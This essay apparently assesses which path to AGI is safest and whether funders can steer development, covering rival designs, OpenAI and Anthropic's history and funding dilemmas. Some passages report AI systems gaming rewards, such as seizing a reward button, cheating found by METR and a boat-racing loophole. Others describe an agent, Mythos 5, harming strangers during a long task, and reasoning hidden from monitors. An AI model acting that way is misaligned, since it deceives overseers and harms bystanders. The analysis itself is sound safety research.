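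An AGI that earns a reward whenever its user presses a button marked "good" could learn to help the user, deceive the user or take control of the button. All three bring rewards, but controlling the button is the most reliable. The programmers could penalise touching the button, but the AGI might then persuade someone else to press it. Byrnes points out that no principle separates a clever solution from a loophole, so a system good enough to find clever solutions will also find loopholes. Existing programs exploit loopholes on a small scale. OpenAI researchers trained one on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

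People often reply that language models have solved this problem, since they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way. Byrnes answers that language models learned how people understand instructions, along with most of their other abilities, by imitating what people write. A brain-like AGI would learn mostly by acting and planning, so it wouldn't get common-sense obedience in the same way.

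Byrnes adds that imitation limits a system, because a system that imitates people can't discover much beyond what people already know. This claim no longer holds up well in mathematics, where AI systems now prove results that people had failed to prove for decades. But developers achieved this partly by adding reinforcement learning, which on Byrnes's account would also weaken the safety that comes from imitation. The cheating that METR found is consistent with this.

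The human brain gives some grounds for hope, because evolution produced a reward function under which most people become reasonably kind. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting, and Byrnes hopes to work out the human equivalents. But even an exact copy of human drives might not be enough to make an AGI safe, because some very capable people care nothing for others, and few kind people have ever had the power that an AGI might have.

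Byrnes doubts that reading the system's internal state would make up for a bad reward function. Researchers would have to interpret millions of unlabelled items that kept changing as the AGI learned. If they paused the AGI to do this, a less careful company would overtake them.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the brain's drives before they work out how the cortex learns, which is a form of differential technology development within neuroscience. Byrnes guesses, while admitting uncertainty, that brain-like AI far beyond human ability is between 5 and 25 years away. On this view, funding that speeds up brain-like AGI without solving the reward problem would change the path to AGI for the worse.

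### Whole brain emulation

An accurate emulation of a person would already have that person's values, so nobody would have to write a reward function for it. Its owners could choose to emulate someone who had behaved well for decades, and would then know more about its character than about the character of any newly trained system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people already know how to explain one another's behaviour in terms of reasons, but both consider emulation far too difficult to rely on.

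Emulation also offers a way to deal with the speed of AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that, even if AI improves gradually, machines will eventually think too fast for people to keep up. People would then have to hand control to faster emulations, to AI systems they trusted, or to both.

Human values may not be safe enough. Plenty of people have behaved well until they gained power. An emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than a brain would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year, and nobody knows what that would do to a person. Its owner could make thousands of copies, edit them, and keep only those that obeyed. The argument from human values is strongest for faithful copies whose owners treat them decently, but competition might make such copies rare.

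Partial progress may be a bigger problem, as with the neural probes in Eth's proposal. To emulate a person, researchers would need a complete map of one brain's wiring, a model of how each type of cell behaves and a computer able to run the result. To build brain-like AGI, they might need only the rule by which the cortex learns. Byrnes and some other researchers think this rule is much the same throughout the cortex. If so, studying a small sample closely could reveal it long before anyone had mapped a whole brain. Engineers would then have the part of the brain that learns, without the drives or memories that made emulation seem safe. This is a serious objection to funding the shared research.

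Emulation is still a very long way off. In 2024 an international group published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even for the fly, the map is only a start. Researchers have used it to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but this is far from reproducing everything that a particular fly had learned.

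### Systems without goals of their own

Another approach is to build highly capable AI that does not pursue goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence could take the form of a growing collection of services rather than a single agent. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, one service would propose plans, another would calculate the loads and a third would estimate the costs, and engineers would choose among the results. Other services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any one system directing the process.

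Drexler's proposal is safer if a system with a narrow task has no reason to seek power. A translation service, for example, finishes when it has translated the text, and more money or computers would not help it much. Developers can also test each service separately and have competing services check one another's work.

Barnett and colleagues seemed to have the stronger case in the old dispute over whether customers would prefer agents to tools. The 2026 incidents raise a different doubt, about whether limiting a system's task is enough to make it safe. Mythos 5 had a limited task with a clear end, and Anthropic found no goal beyond it. But the task took many hours and the model had broad freedom to act, which was enough for it to harm strangers. Limiting a task restricts what a system tries to achieve, but not how it does so. Drexler's services would also need tight limits on their actions,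 and customers often buy agents to avoid such limits.

Drexler expected developers to build many specialised systems. Companies instead trained a few general models and used them for nearly everything, though they often run many copies on separate parts of a job. This has some of the advantages Drexler described, because people can check the work when one copy passes it to another. But the copies are more likely to share faults than specialised systems would be, because they all come from the same training.

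Bengio's Scientist AI goes further, because it would only estimate probabilities and never act. Bengio worries that ordinary training may teach a system to influence events by rewarding it for what happens after it answers. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will probably fail, so customers withdraw their savings and the bank fails. If developers then reward the forecast for coming true, they encourage forecasts that cause what they predict. Scientist AI would instead learn to match the evidence it already had, so it would get no reward for causing a bank run.

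A user could still write a short program that turns such a predictor into an agent. The program would list a thousand possible actions, have the predictor estimate how likely each was to achieve whatever goal the user chose, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. The predictor's honesty would make the agent more effective. LawZero can refuse to sell its system for this purpose, but it can't stop others from using the same method.

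Training a system to predict what is true is also hard because most text records what people believe. A system that learns from it may answer as a well-informed person would, even where that person would be wrong. Bengio and colleagues plan to prevent this by labeling ordinary text as claims. There are also no verified answers to train on for the most important questions about an AI system's future actions.

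Byrnes would add that a system with no preferences about the future will be outcompeted by one that has them, because it is hard to get things done without wanting to. This objection is strongest against replacing agents with Scientist AI, and much weaker against using it as a guardrail, since the agent would still do the work. A guardrail could also check an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own account of them, a kind of check that would have helped with Mythos 5.

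### Systems with mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, makes the strongest claims for safety. It proposes systems that would act only after a verifier had checked that their actions were safe within a mathematical model of the world. The verifier could check either a proof or a calculated limit on the probability of harm. ARIA's gatekeeper was an attempt to build such a system.

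With such a guarantee, nobody needs to know the AI system's goals or whether its written reasoning matches its actual reasoning. A harmful plan fails the check no matter how persuasively the system argues for it. This would be a large improvement over a monitor that the system could persuade to approve a harmful plan.

Engineers have proved important properties of real software. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write proofs much faster than people, so the labor required is becoming less of an obstacle.

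Describing the world correctly is harder, because a proof covers only what is in the model. The seL4 proof holds only if the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let programs read memory they should not have had access to. The seL4 developers had to add a protection for affected processors, although nobody had found a mistake in the proof.

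A small amount of doubt about the model can overwhelm a precise guarantee. Suppose a verifier shows that a plan for running an electricity grid has at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, provided that the model is right. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, and such an omission would cause a disaster one time in ten, the true risk is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

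or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the guaranteed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the model.

Engineers understand electricity grids well enough to make that doubt fairly small. They can't do so for a system that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, because they would need a mathematical model of human bodies or societies and a definition of harm that covered every case. Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious and include its own uncertainty, and that AI systems can help to write it. But a model that treats almost any outcome as possible will rule out almost every useful action. The approach looks promising for software and some industrial controls, but much less so for a system that does most intellectual work.

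### Comparing the candidates

Only language agents have a long record of failures, because nobody has built the other designs at a similar level of ability. In 2023 language agents also looked safe on paper, for reasons about as good as those that now favour Scientist AI. Developers then changed the training to make the agents more useful, and some of those reasons no longer applied. Any design that had to compete for customers would face the same pressure to become more useful.

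The comparison still supports some preferences. Byrnes makes a fairly strong case that a brain-like AGI would be harder to control than a system that mostly imitates people. Language agents that reason in readable text and are rewarded for sound steps would probably be safer than equally capable ones that reason without words and are rewarded only for results. A company can choose the safer kind of language agent without leaving its present paradigm, so the differences between kinds of language agent may matter more for steering in the next few years than the differences between paradigms.

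| Candidate | Claimed advantage | Main doubt | Distance from competing with today's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language agents | People can state goals in plain language and read the agent's plans and reasoning | Training for results encourages cheating, and the reasoning is becoming less informative | None: they are today's leading systems |
| Brain-like AGI | Engineers could leave out dangerous human drives | It needs some reward function, and nobody knows a safe one | No working system; perhaps 5 to 25 years, on Byrnes's guess |
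| Whole brain emulation | A copy of a person has human values | Partial progress may produce brain-like AGI first | Very far: a fly's wiring map is complete, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons |
| Comprehensive AI services | Narrow tasks give a system no reason to seek power | A system can do harm while pursuing a narrow task, and customers want agents | Competitive in some specialised fields, but general models do most other work |
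| Scientist AI | A predictor gains nothing by influencing events | Users can turn it into an agent, and truth is hard to train for | No finished system; a guardrail for existing models is likely to come first |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A proof does not depend on trusting the AI system | The proof is only as good as its model of the world | Usable for some software; far from general intellectual work |

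## How can an attempt to steer make matters worse?

A foundation can do harm even by backing an AGI design that looks safer than its rivals. The design may be worse than it looks. Even if it is safer, the foundation's money may make AGI arrive sooner or provoke competitors, and other people may object that they weren't consulted. The most important cases so far are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders started them partly out of fear of AI.

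### Misjudging which technology is safer

People often summarize differential technology development as the rule that defensive technologies should come before offensive ones. Nielsen has found that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive, and that people on both sides often call the answer obvious.

| Technology | How it might reduce danger | How it might increase danger |
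|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kept for retaliation | They deter an attack | They can devastate a country, and their owner might use them first |
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner fears retaliation less and may be readier to strike |
| Brain-computer interface | It might help people keep up with superintelligent AI | A company or government could use it to influence what people think |
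| Vaccine | It protects people from disease | An attacker could immunise its own side before spreading the disease |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | It might limit global warming | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it |

Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but the other cases are harder to judge. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, partly because it helps governments enforce rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless somebody designs it very carefully.

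Inventors and governments have made worse mistakes about the effects of new technology. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that did not reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to develop the stealth bomber.

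Bostrom's 2002 argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology is a good test of how far people can trust such judgements. He feared tiny machines that copied themselves in the wild, and argued that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first such machines and a defence against them. Superintelligence would bring its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face those eventually whatever they did.

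Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. Sandberg adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to remove some risks, and that it might create new ones. Even if people must eventually face the dangers of superintelligence, they may still gain by preparing first. If the dangers that superintelligence could remove have a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, waiting ten years would add about 2 percentage points of risk. The wait would be well worth it if ten years of safety research cut the risk from superintelligence itself from 20 to 15 percent. Bostrom's argument holds only if the other dangers are much greater than in this example or the research achieves very little.

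Nielsen suspects that people's views about which technology is protective depend on the danger they are discussing at the time, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is superintelligence now. But Nielsen finds it at least plausible that, as Bostrom concludes, people will need superintelligence to develop protection against other technologies.

Sandberg thinks people can anticipate a risk fairly well when it comes from a technology's defining feature, such as the energy of a nuclear explosion, or when the technology improves in small steps. They do worst with general-purpose technologies that have many indirect effects, and AGI would be about as general-purpose as a technology can be. A funder should therefore be more confident that a design has a particular useful feature, such as reasoning that people can read, than that it is safer overall.

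Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent people from different backgrounds. A funder could pay in stages and stop if the assessments got worse. But waiting until the answer is clear leaves people with less influence, a problem Sandberg describes using the Collingridge dilemma. People have the most influence over a technology when it is new, but that is also when they know least about what it will do.

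### Adding a competitor instead of replacing one

A safer approach to AGI could grow alongside the riskier one instead of replacing it. AGI would then probably arrive sooner, because either approach might produce it. Similarly, solar panels are now cheap, but the world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024 because demand for energy had also grown.

Suppose the leading approach has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI each year, and a foundation creates a safer one that has a 5 percent chance. In the last column of the table, the leading companies respond by borrowing ideas or working faster, which raises their chance to 13 percent a year.

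| | Leading approach alone | With a safer rival | With a safer rival and a faster leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within ten years | 65% | 79% | 85% |
| The riskier kind arrives within ten years, and no later than the safer kind | 65% | 55% | 64% |

If the leader does not speed up, the foundation lowers the chance of the worse outcome by 10 percentage points, though people have less time to prepare for either kind of AGI. If the leader does speed up, people still lose that time, but the foundation hardly lowers the chance of the worse outcome. Whether the leader speeds up can therefore matter as much as how good the new design is.

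Safety research can have this effect too. Nielsen and many others have argued that some of it has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence. A likely example is the method of training AI on human judgements, which Christiano and others developed partly as safety research. It led to ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into language models. The method also made the models easier to control, so developing it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

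A new approach is more likely to replace the old one if its developers publish selectively and if it takes scarce researchers and chips away from the old approach. Even then, governments may have to restrict the old approach, as they did with CFCs.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic joined the race

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading company working towards AGI, the year before.

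That December Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". It hoped to become a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Its researchers would publish their work, and it would share any patents. Donors had pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years. The press release, as reproduced at the time in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

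In its 2018 charter, OpenAI recognised the danger of a race and promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. It would typically do this once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also said in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

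Staying near the front was expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could accept investors' money but capped their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, still cited the cap and the promise to help a rival as protections against dangerous incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. It also rewrote its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely", according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces that deletion to the 2024 version.

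In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*. They leave out the promise to step aside, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. The promise had always been weak, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources said personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before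 it had a product.

Anthropic's reasoning resembled Altman's in 2015. It calls its strategy a "calculated bet". It believes that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that position to others. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in mid-2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling its own chatbot the following March.

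In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. That November it sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). It warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

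The day before trading began, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as the work of a rare coalition. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the organisers' main complaints are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, weakened its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

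More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They included safety researchers, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible. This range of opinion makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's view, but it also means the signatories agree on little beyond their criticism. Some of them, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI, also run AI companies.

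An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety". It hopes to prove that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to match it. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

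The evidence for a race to the top is mixed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) but got only a C+. The index put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Companies would do this if they were competing on safety. But the index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a wider retreat from promises, as one would expect if competition were weakening them.

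OpenAI probably did more than Anthropic to start the race to build AGI. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, few well-funded groups were trying to build AGI. Google was in no hurry to sell a chatbot until ChatGPT appeared. The race was already under way when Anthropic was founded in 2021. If Anthropic's founders had not started a company, some of them might have stayed at OpenAI and helped it move faster, or perhaps more carefully. But Anthropic has become one of the strongest competitors, which gives the others a reason to hurry.

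OpenAI's early work also changed the direction of AI. Its founders did not plan to make language models the main path to AGI, and spent much of their early effort on systems that learned to play games. If language agents are safer than agents trained from scratch by trial and error, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued, OpenAI may have accidentally improved the path while shortening the time available to prepare.

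The same reasoning keeps leading people to start new competitors. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, left to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. A founder who distrusts every existing company can always argue for starting another. Before funding the new company, a funder could ask what it would do if a rival pulled ahead, and whether anyone outside the company could make it keep to that answer.

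### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody, such as revealing a secret or releasing a new organism. Sandberg explains that they may all mean well and agree about what is good, but their judgements will still differ because people make mistakes. If the action is harmful, one mistaken person is enough to cause the harm.

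Suppose five funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one funds it is 41 percent. With twenty funders it would be 88 percent, even though each funder's chance of error is still 10 percent.

The five funders could agree that none of them will go ahead unless at least three approve. That would cut the chance of funding the harmful project to less than 1 percent, but it would also block good projects. Suppose a project would make AI safer and each funder has a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that it gets funded is 97 percent if the funders act separately, but 50 percent under the majority rule. Sandberg therefore thinks protective technologies benefit when a single funder can go ahead.

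The majority rule makes the most sense for actions that nobody can undo. If a funder pays researchers to find out how the cortex learns and they publish the answer, nobody can make it secret again. But a funder who pays for software to monitor AI agents can stop if the software doesn't help.

A funder who is alone in favour of a project should also ask why. Suppose the project is initially as likely to be good as harmful, and five funders each judge such projects correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of one another. If one approves and four refuse, the approval cancels out one refusal, and each of the other three refusals multiplies the odds of harm by nine. The odds that the project is harmful are then 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, to 1.

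Real refusals are rarely such strong evidence. Funders who share advisers and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so a funder may learn little more from four refusals than from one. The others may also have refused for reasons unrelated to danger. When CIFAR backed neural networks in 2004, most other funders had stayed away because they doubted the method would work, which had no bearing on whether it was dangerous. The simplest remedy is to ask the other funders why they refused.

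### Drawing attention to a dangerous approach

Asking for advice about a dangerous idea spreads it, and a public warning spreads it much further. People may respond by building the thing they were warned about. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. Silence can also reveal an idea. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one.

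The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that warnings of an AI catastrophe have a "Streisand effect", named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who made an obscure photograph of her house famous by suing over it. It says the warnings make AI seem all-powerful, which encourages people to use it and helps the industry. The warnings also support the idea that the United States must keep dangerous AI away from China. The institute even says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

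OpenAI's founding fits this argument well, because its founders feared AI and ended up building more of it, but the institute has much less evidence about warnings in general. The institute also thinks the systems are far less capable than both their promoters and their critics claim, a view that was easier to believe in 2025 than now.

Warning people about an approach to AGI can attract developers to it, especially if the approach is little known. Language models already get so much money and attention that another warning about them will attract few more developers. A warning about brain-like AGI could attract more. Byrnes says it would be both more capable and more dangerous than language models, and an investor might notice only the claim about capability. People who worry about a little-known approach can explain why it is dangerous without explaining how to build it, or share technical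 details with funders in private. But they can't keep everything private if they want a government to act, because voters and legislators will need reasons.

### Discarding safety knowledge

A developer who switches to a new design loses some of what people have learned about making the old one safe. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it had done its best safety work with its most capable models. Developers learned how agents cheat, and how they explain away inconvenient evidence, by studying agents that did it. A monitor that reads a language model's reasoning would be useless with a system that did not reason in words.

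Developers could still restrict a new system's access to the internet, block harmful actions and let outsiders test it, whatever its design. A new design would weaken methods that depend on how a system works internally more than those that limit what it can do.

People often don't understand a new technology's faults until there have been accidents. Nielsen cites the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet. Three Comets crashed in the plane's first year, but other manufacturers learned quickly, and flying became very safe. Language models made their first mistakes when they were too weak to do much damage. If a company switched to a new design shortly before AGI, the new system might make its first mistakes when it was already very capable.

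OpenAI has an interest in saying that safety research needs the most capable models, because it sells them. Nielsen accepts that companies may need better systems to learn how to control them, but thinks building them is also likely to be destabilising. What companies learn about control is losing some of its value anyway, because newer models do more of their reasoning where it can't be seen.

Keeping an old design and adding safeguards later may not work well either. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg writes that the armed forces resented the locks and that the codes may have been all zeros for years. A new design with safety built in could be worth losing some experience with the old one. Its developers could regain some of that experience by testing small versions early, when failures would still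 be minor.

### Choosing for everyone

Someone who avoided all these mistakes would still be making a decision on behalf of other people. Nielsen points out that differential technology development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives power to those who understand and build it. In Nielsen's view, people who want to hasten superintelligence and people who fear it both feel able to influence technology, but for many others it is "something done to them".

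In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether researchers should share the goal of AGI at all. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is a false impression of consensus. For example, OpenAI publicly defines AGI by the work it can do, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Another is what they call a goal lottery, in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money rather than its merits. They also argue that experts in other fields, researchers without large computers and the people AI will affect have too little say.

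Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, spread computing power more evenly among them and involve more people in choosing them. They doubt that a new benchmark, such as the one behind the ARC Prize, will broaden research much, because researchers end up chasing the top score on that too. If they are right, a foundation that asks which path to AGI is safest has skipped the question of whether to pursue AGI or build tools for particular purposes.

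They concede that researchers might be able to keep the goal and define it better. But they think people like AGI as a goal mainly because it would unite the field, and uniting the field conflicts with pursuing many different goals. They also worry that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however AGI is defined. That worry is less persuasive now that AI systems can do more kinds of work. The argument about who gets to choose is stronger if AGI is near, because the choice would soon affect everyone.

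Deciding not to steer also leaves the choice to a small group. The French company Mistral, responding to its poor score in the safety index, told Axios that it was risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone else. Mistral has a commercial interest in saying so, because it publishes its models' weights for others to use and modify. But the leading companies share the concern, at least in public. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promised to resist AI's potential to concentrate power in the hands of a few. If nobody steers, AI's direction will depend mostly on what those companies, their investors and their customers want, and people who neither buy AI nor invest in it will have very little influence.

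A government's attempt to steer is easier to justify than a foundation's, because voters can remove a government that makes a bad choice but not a foundation's board. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want processes that let everyone take part and object, and that hold decision-makers to account. Such processes are slow, and one country's voters can't give consent for the rest of the world.

Consent matters more for some measures than for others. A government needs wide agreement before it forbids a design, because the ban takes away an option that some people may want. A foundation that funds a neglected design leaves everyone else free to ignore it, but the funding still affects them if it makes AGI arrive sooner.

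## When is an attempt to steer worth making?

A foundation that wants to back a safer kind of AGI can change a lot for little money if it acts early, but it may back the wrong design. If it waits for clear evidence, the leading approach may by then have too many customers, chips and trained staff for any foundation to displace it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in a 1980 book. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his remark that once a technology's harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Lock-in is one reason, since a lead becomes harder to reverse as it grows.

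Genus and Stirling say that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but ignore his remedies. He relied less on better forecasts than on choosing technologies that people can correct. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, and when nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. In case studies that included nuclear power, tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, he found four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure.

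The leading AI systems of 2026 fit most of this description, because they need expensive data centres full of specialised chips. But a company can retrain a model in months, whereas a nuclear power station takes years to build. Companies could therefore correct a mistake in how they train language models much faster than a mistake about which chips to buy.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers used more because supply was plentiful, and the forecasts then looked correct. AI companies that build data centres for language models in case demand grows may create some of that demand. Collingridge thought competition made such mistakes harder to correct, because rivals try to perfect the same technology instead of exploring others.

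### Is it already too late?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who warns about brain-like AGI, counts about a dozen research programmes that could lead to AGI and thinks more than one will probably work. He believes people could speed up the safest and slow down the others if three conditions are met.

1. Safety researchers find out which programmes are more likely to produce safe AGI.
2. They convince experts widely, with arguments that others can follow.
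3. They do this long before any of the programmes gets close to AGI.

Byrnes stresses the need to act early. Once somebody has published the code for a very powerful system, nobody can stop others from using and improving it. A programme that still needs decades of work and dozens of new ideas is much easier to redirect.

By that standard, it is too late to steer the world away from language agents. They are already the leading systems, and anyone can download and modify some of the smaller models. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even if experts agreed tomorrow that another paradigm was safer, that paradigm would have little time to catch up.

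People can still influence which kind of language agent companies build. A company can keep its agents' reasoning readable without switching to a different paradigm, and experts can check the case for doing so against records of what agents did. But this opportunity is shrinking too, as newer models do more of their reasoning where people can't see it.

There may still be time to steer brain-like AGI and whole brain emulation, but too little is known about them because nobody has a working system to test. Jeff Hawkins and Byrnes agree on much of the brain's anatomy but disagree about whether an AGI based on it would be safe. An argument that has not settled their dispute is unlikely to persuade a whole field to change course.

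There may also be less time to steer than the amount of remaining work suggests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If work on an early-stage approach sped up as much, twenty years of research would take about ten. World models are between the early and entrenched stages. They already have investors and working prototypes but don't yet compete with language agents at most intellectual work, so researchers can learn something from real systems before the approach becomes entrenched.

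### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented, and only show how the parts of the decision fit together. Suppose AGI could arrive by either of two paths. The leading path carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the safer one carries 6 percent. The safer path has a 20 percent chance of winning, and a foundation's project would raise that to 21 percent. The project then lowers the overall risk by

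0.01 × (10 − 6) = 0.04 percentage points.

A 0.04 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone is small but not negligible, because it would save more than 3 million lives on average.

Suppose each month of preparation before AGI lowers the risk by 0.1 points. A project that brings AGI forward by 0.4 months, or 12 days, cancels its own benefit. It could do that by, for example, publishing a training method that the leading companies copy. Nobody could measure a change of 12 days, so the foundation might never learn whether it had helped.

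The foundation may also have the two paths the wrong way round. If there is a 30 percent chance of this, the expected gain is

0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.016 points,

and bringing AGI forward by five days is enough to cancel it. With a 50 percent chance of error, the project does no good on average.

| Case | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The foundation has certainly identified the safer path | −0.04 points |
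| It has a 30% chance of being wrong | −0.016 points |
| It has a 30% chance of being wrong, and AGI comes 12 days sooner | +0.024 points |
| It waits until the chance of error is 10%, but its money now has half the effect | −0.016 points |

The last row quantifies Collingridge's dilemma. Cutting the chance of error from 30 to 10 percent doubles the value of each dollar, so waiting is worthwhile only if the foundation keeps more than half of its influence in the meantime. It probably would for an approach with few researchers and no customers, but probably not for one that companies are about to scale up.

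The foundation should also compare steering with ordinary safety work. The leading path has an 80 percent chance of winning in this example, so a monitoring method that cut that path's risk from 10 to 9.95 percent would also reduce overall risk by 0.04 percentage points. Steering has to beat that alternative, and is most likely to where the paths differ greatly in safety and a modest grant can noticeably change a small field.

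### Can steering work late?

Sandbrink et al. think people sometimes have enough foresight and influence over timing to steer. In the 2022 version of their paper, which Sandberg co-wrote, they add that steering can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology.

Their model case, low-emission energy, helps to explain why. The damage from coal builds up year by year, so replacing a power station late still prevents its future emissions. The same reasoning applies to AI harms that accumulate, such as fraud. It doesn't apply to an irreversible loss of control, so an attempt to steer towards a different kind of AGI has to succeed before that happens.

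Sandbrink and colleagues also became more cautious about their proposal. In 2022 they offered differential technology development as a principle, but in a 2023 revision they present it as one way to generate policy options, which people should then assess more broadly. That broader assessment seems right for AGI, since a design can look better on the one danger a funder has in mind and worse on others.

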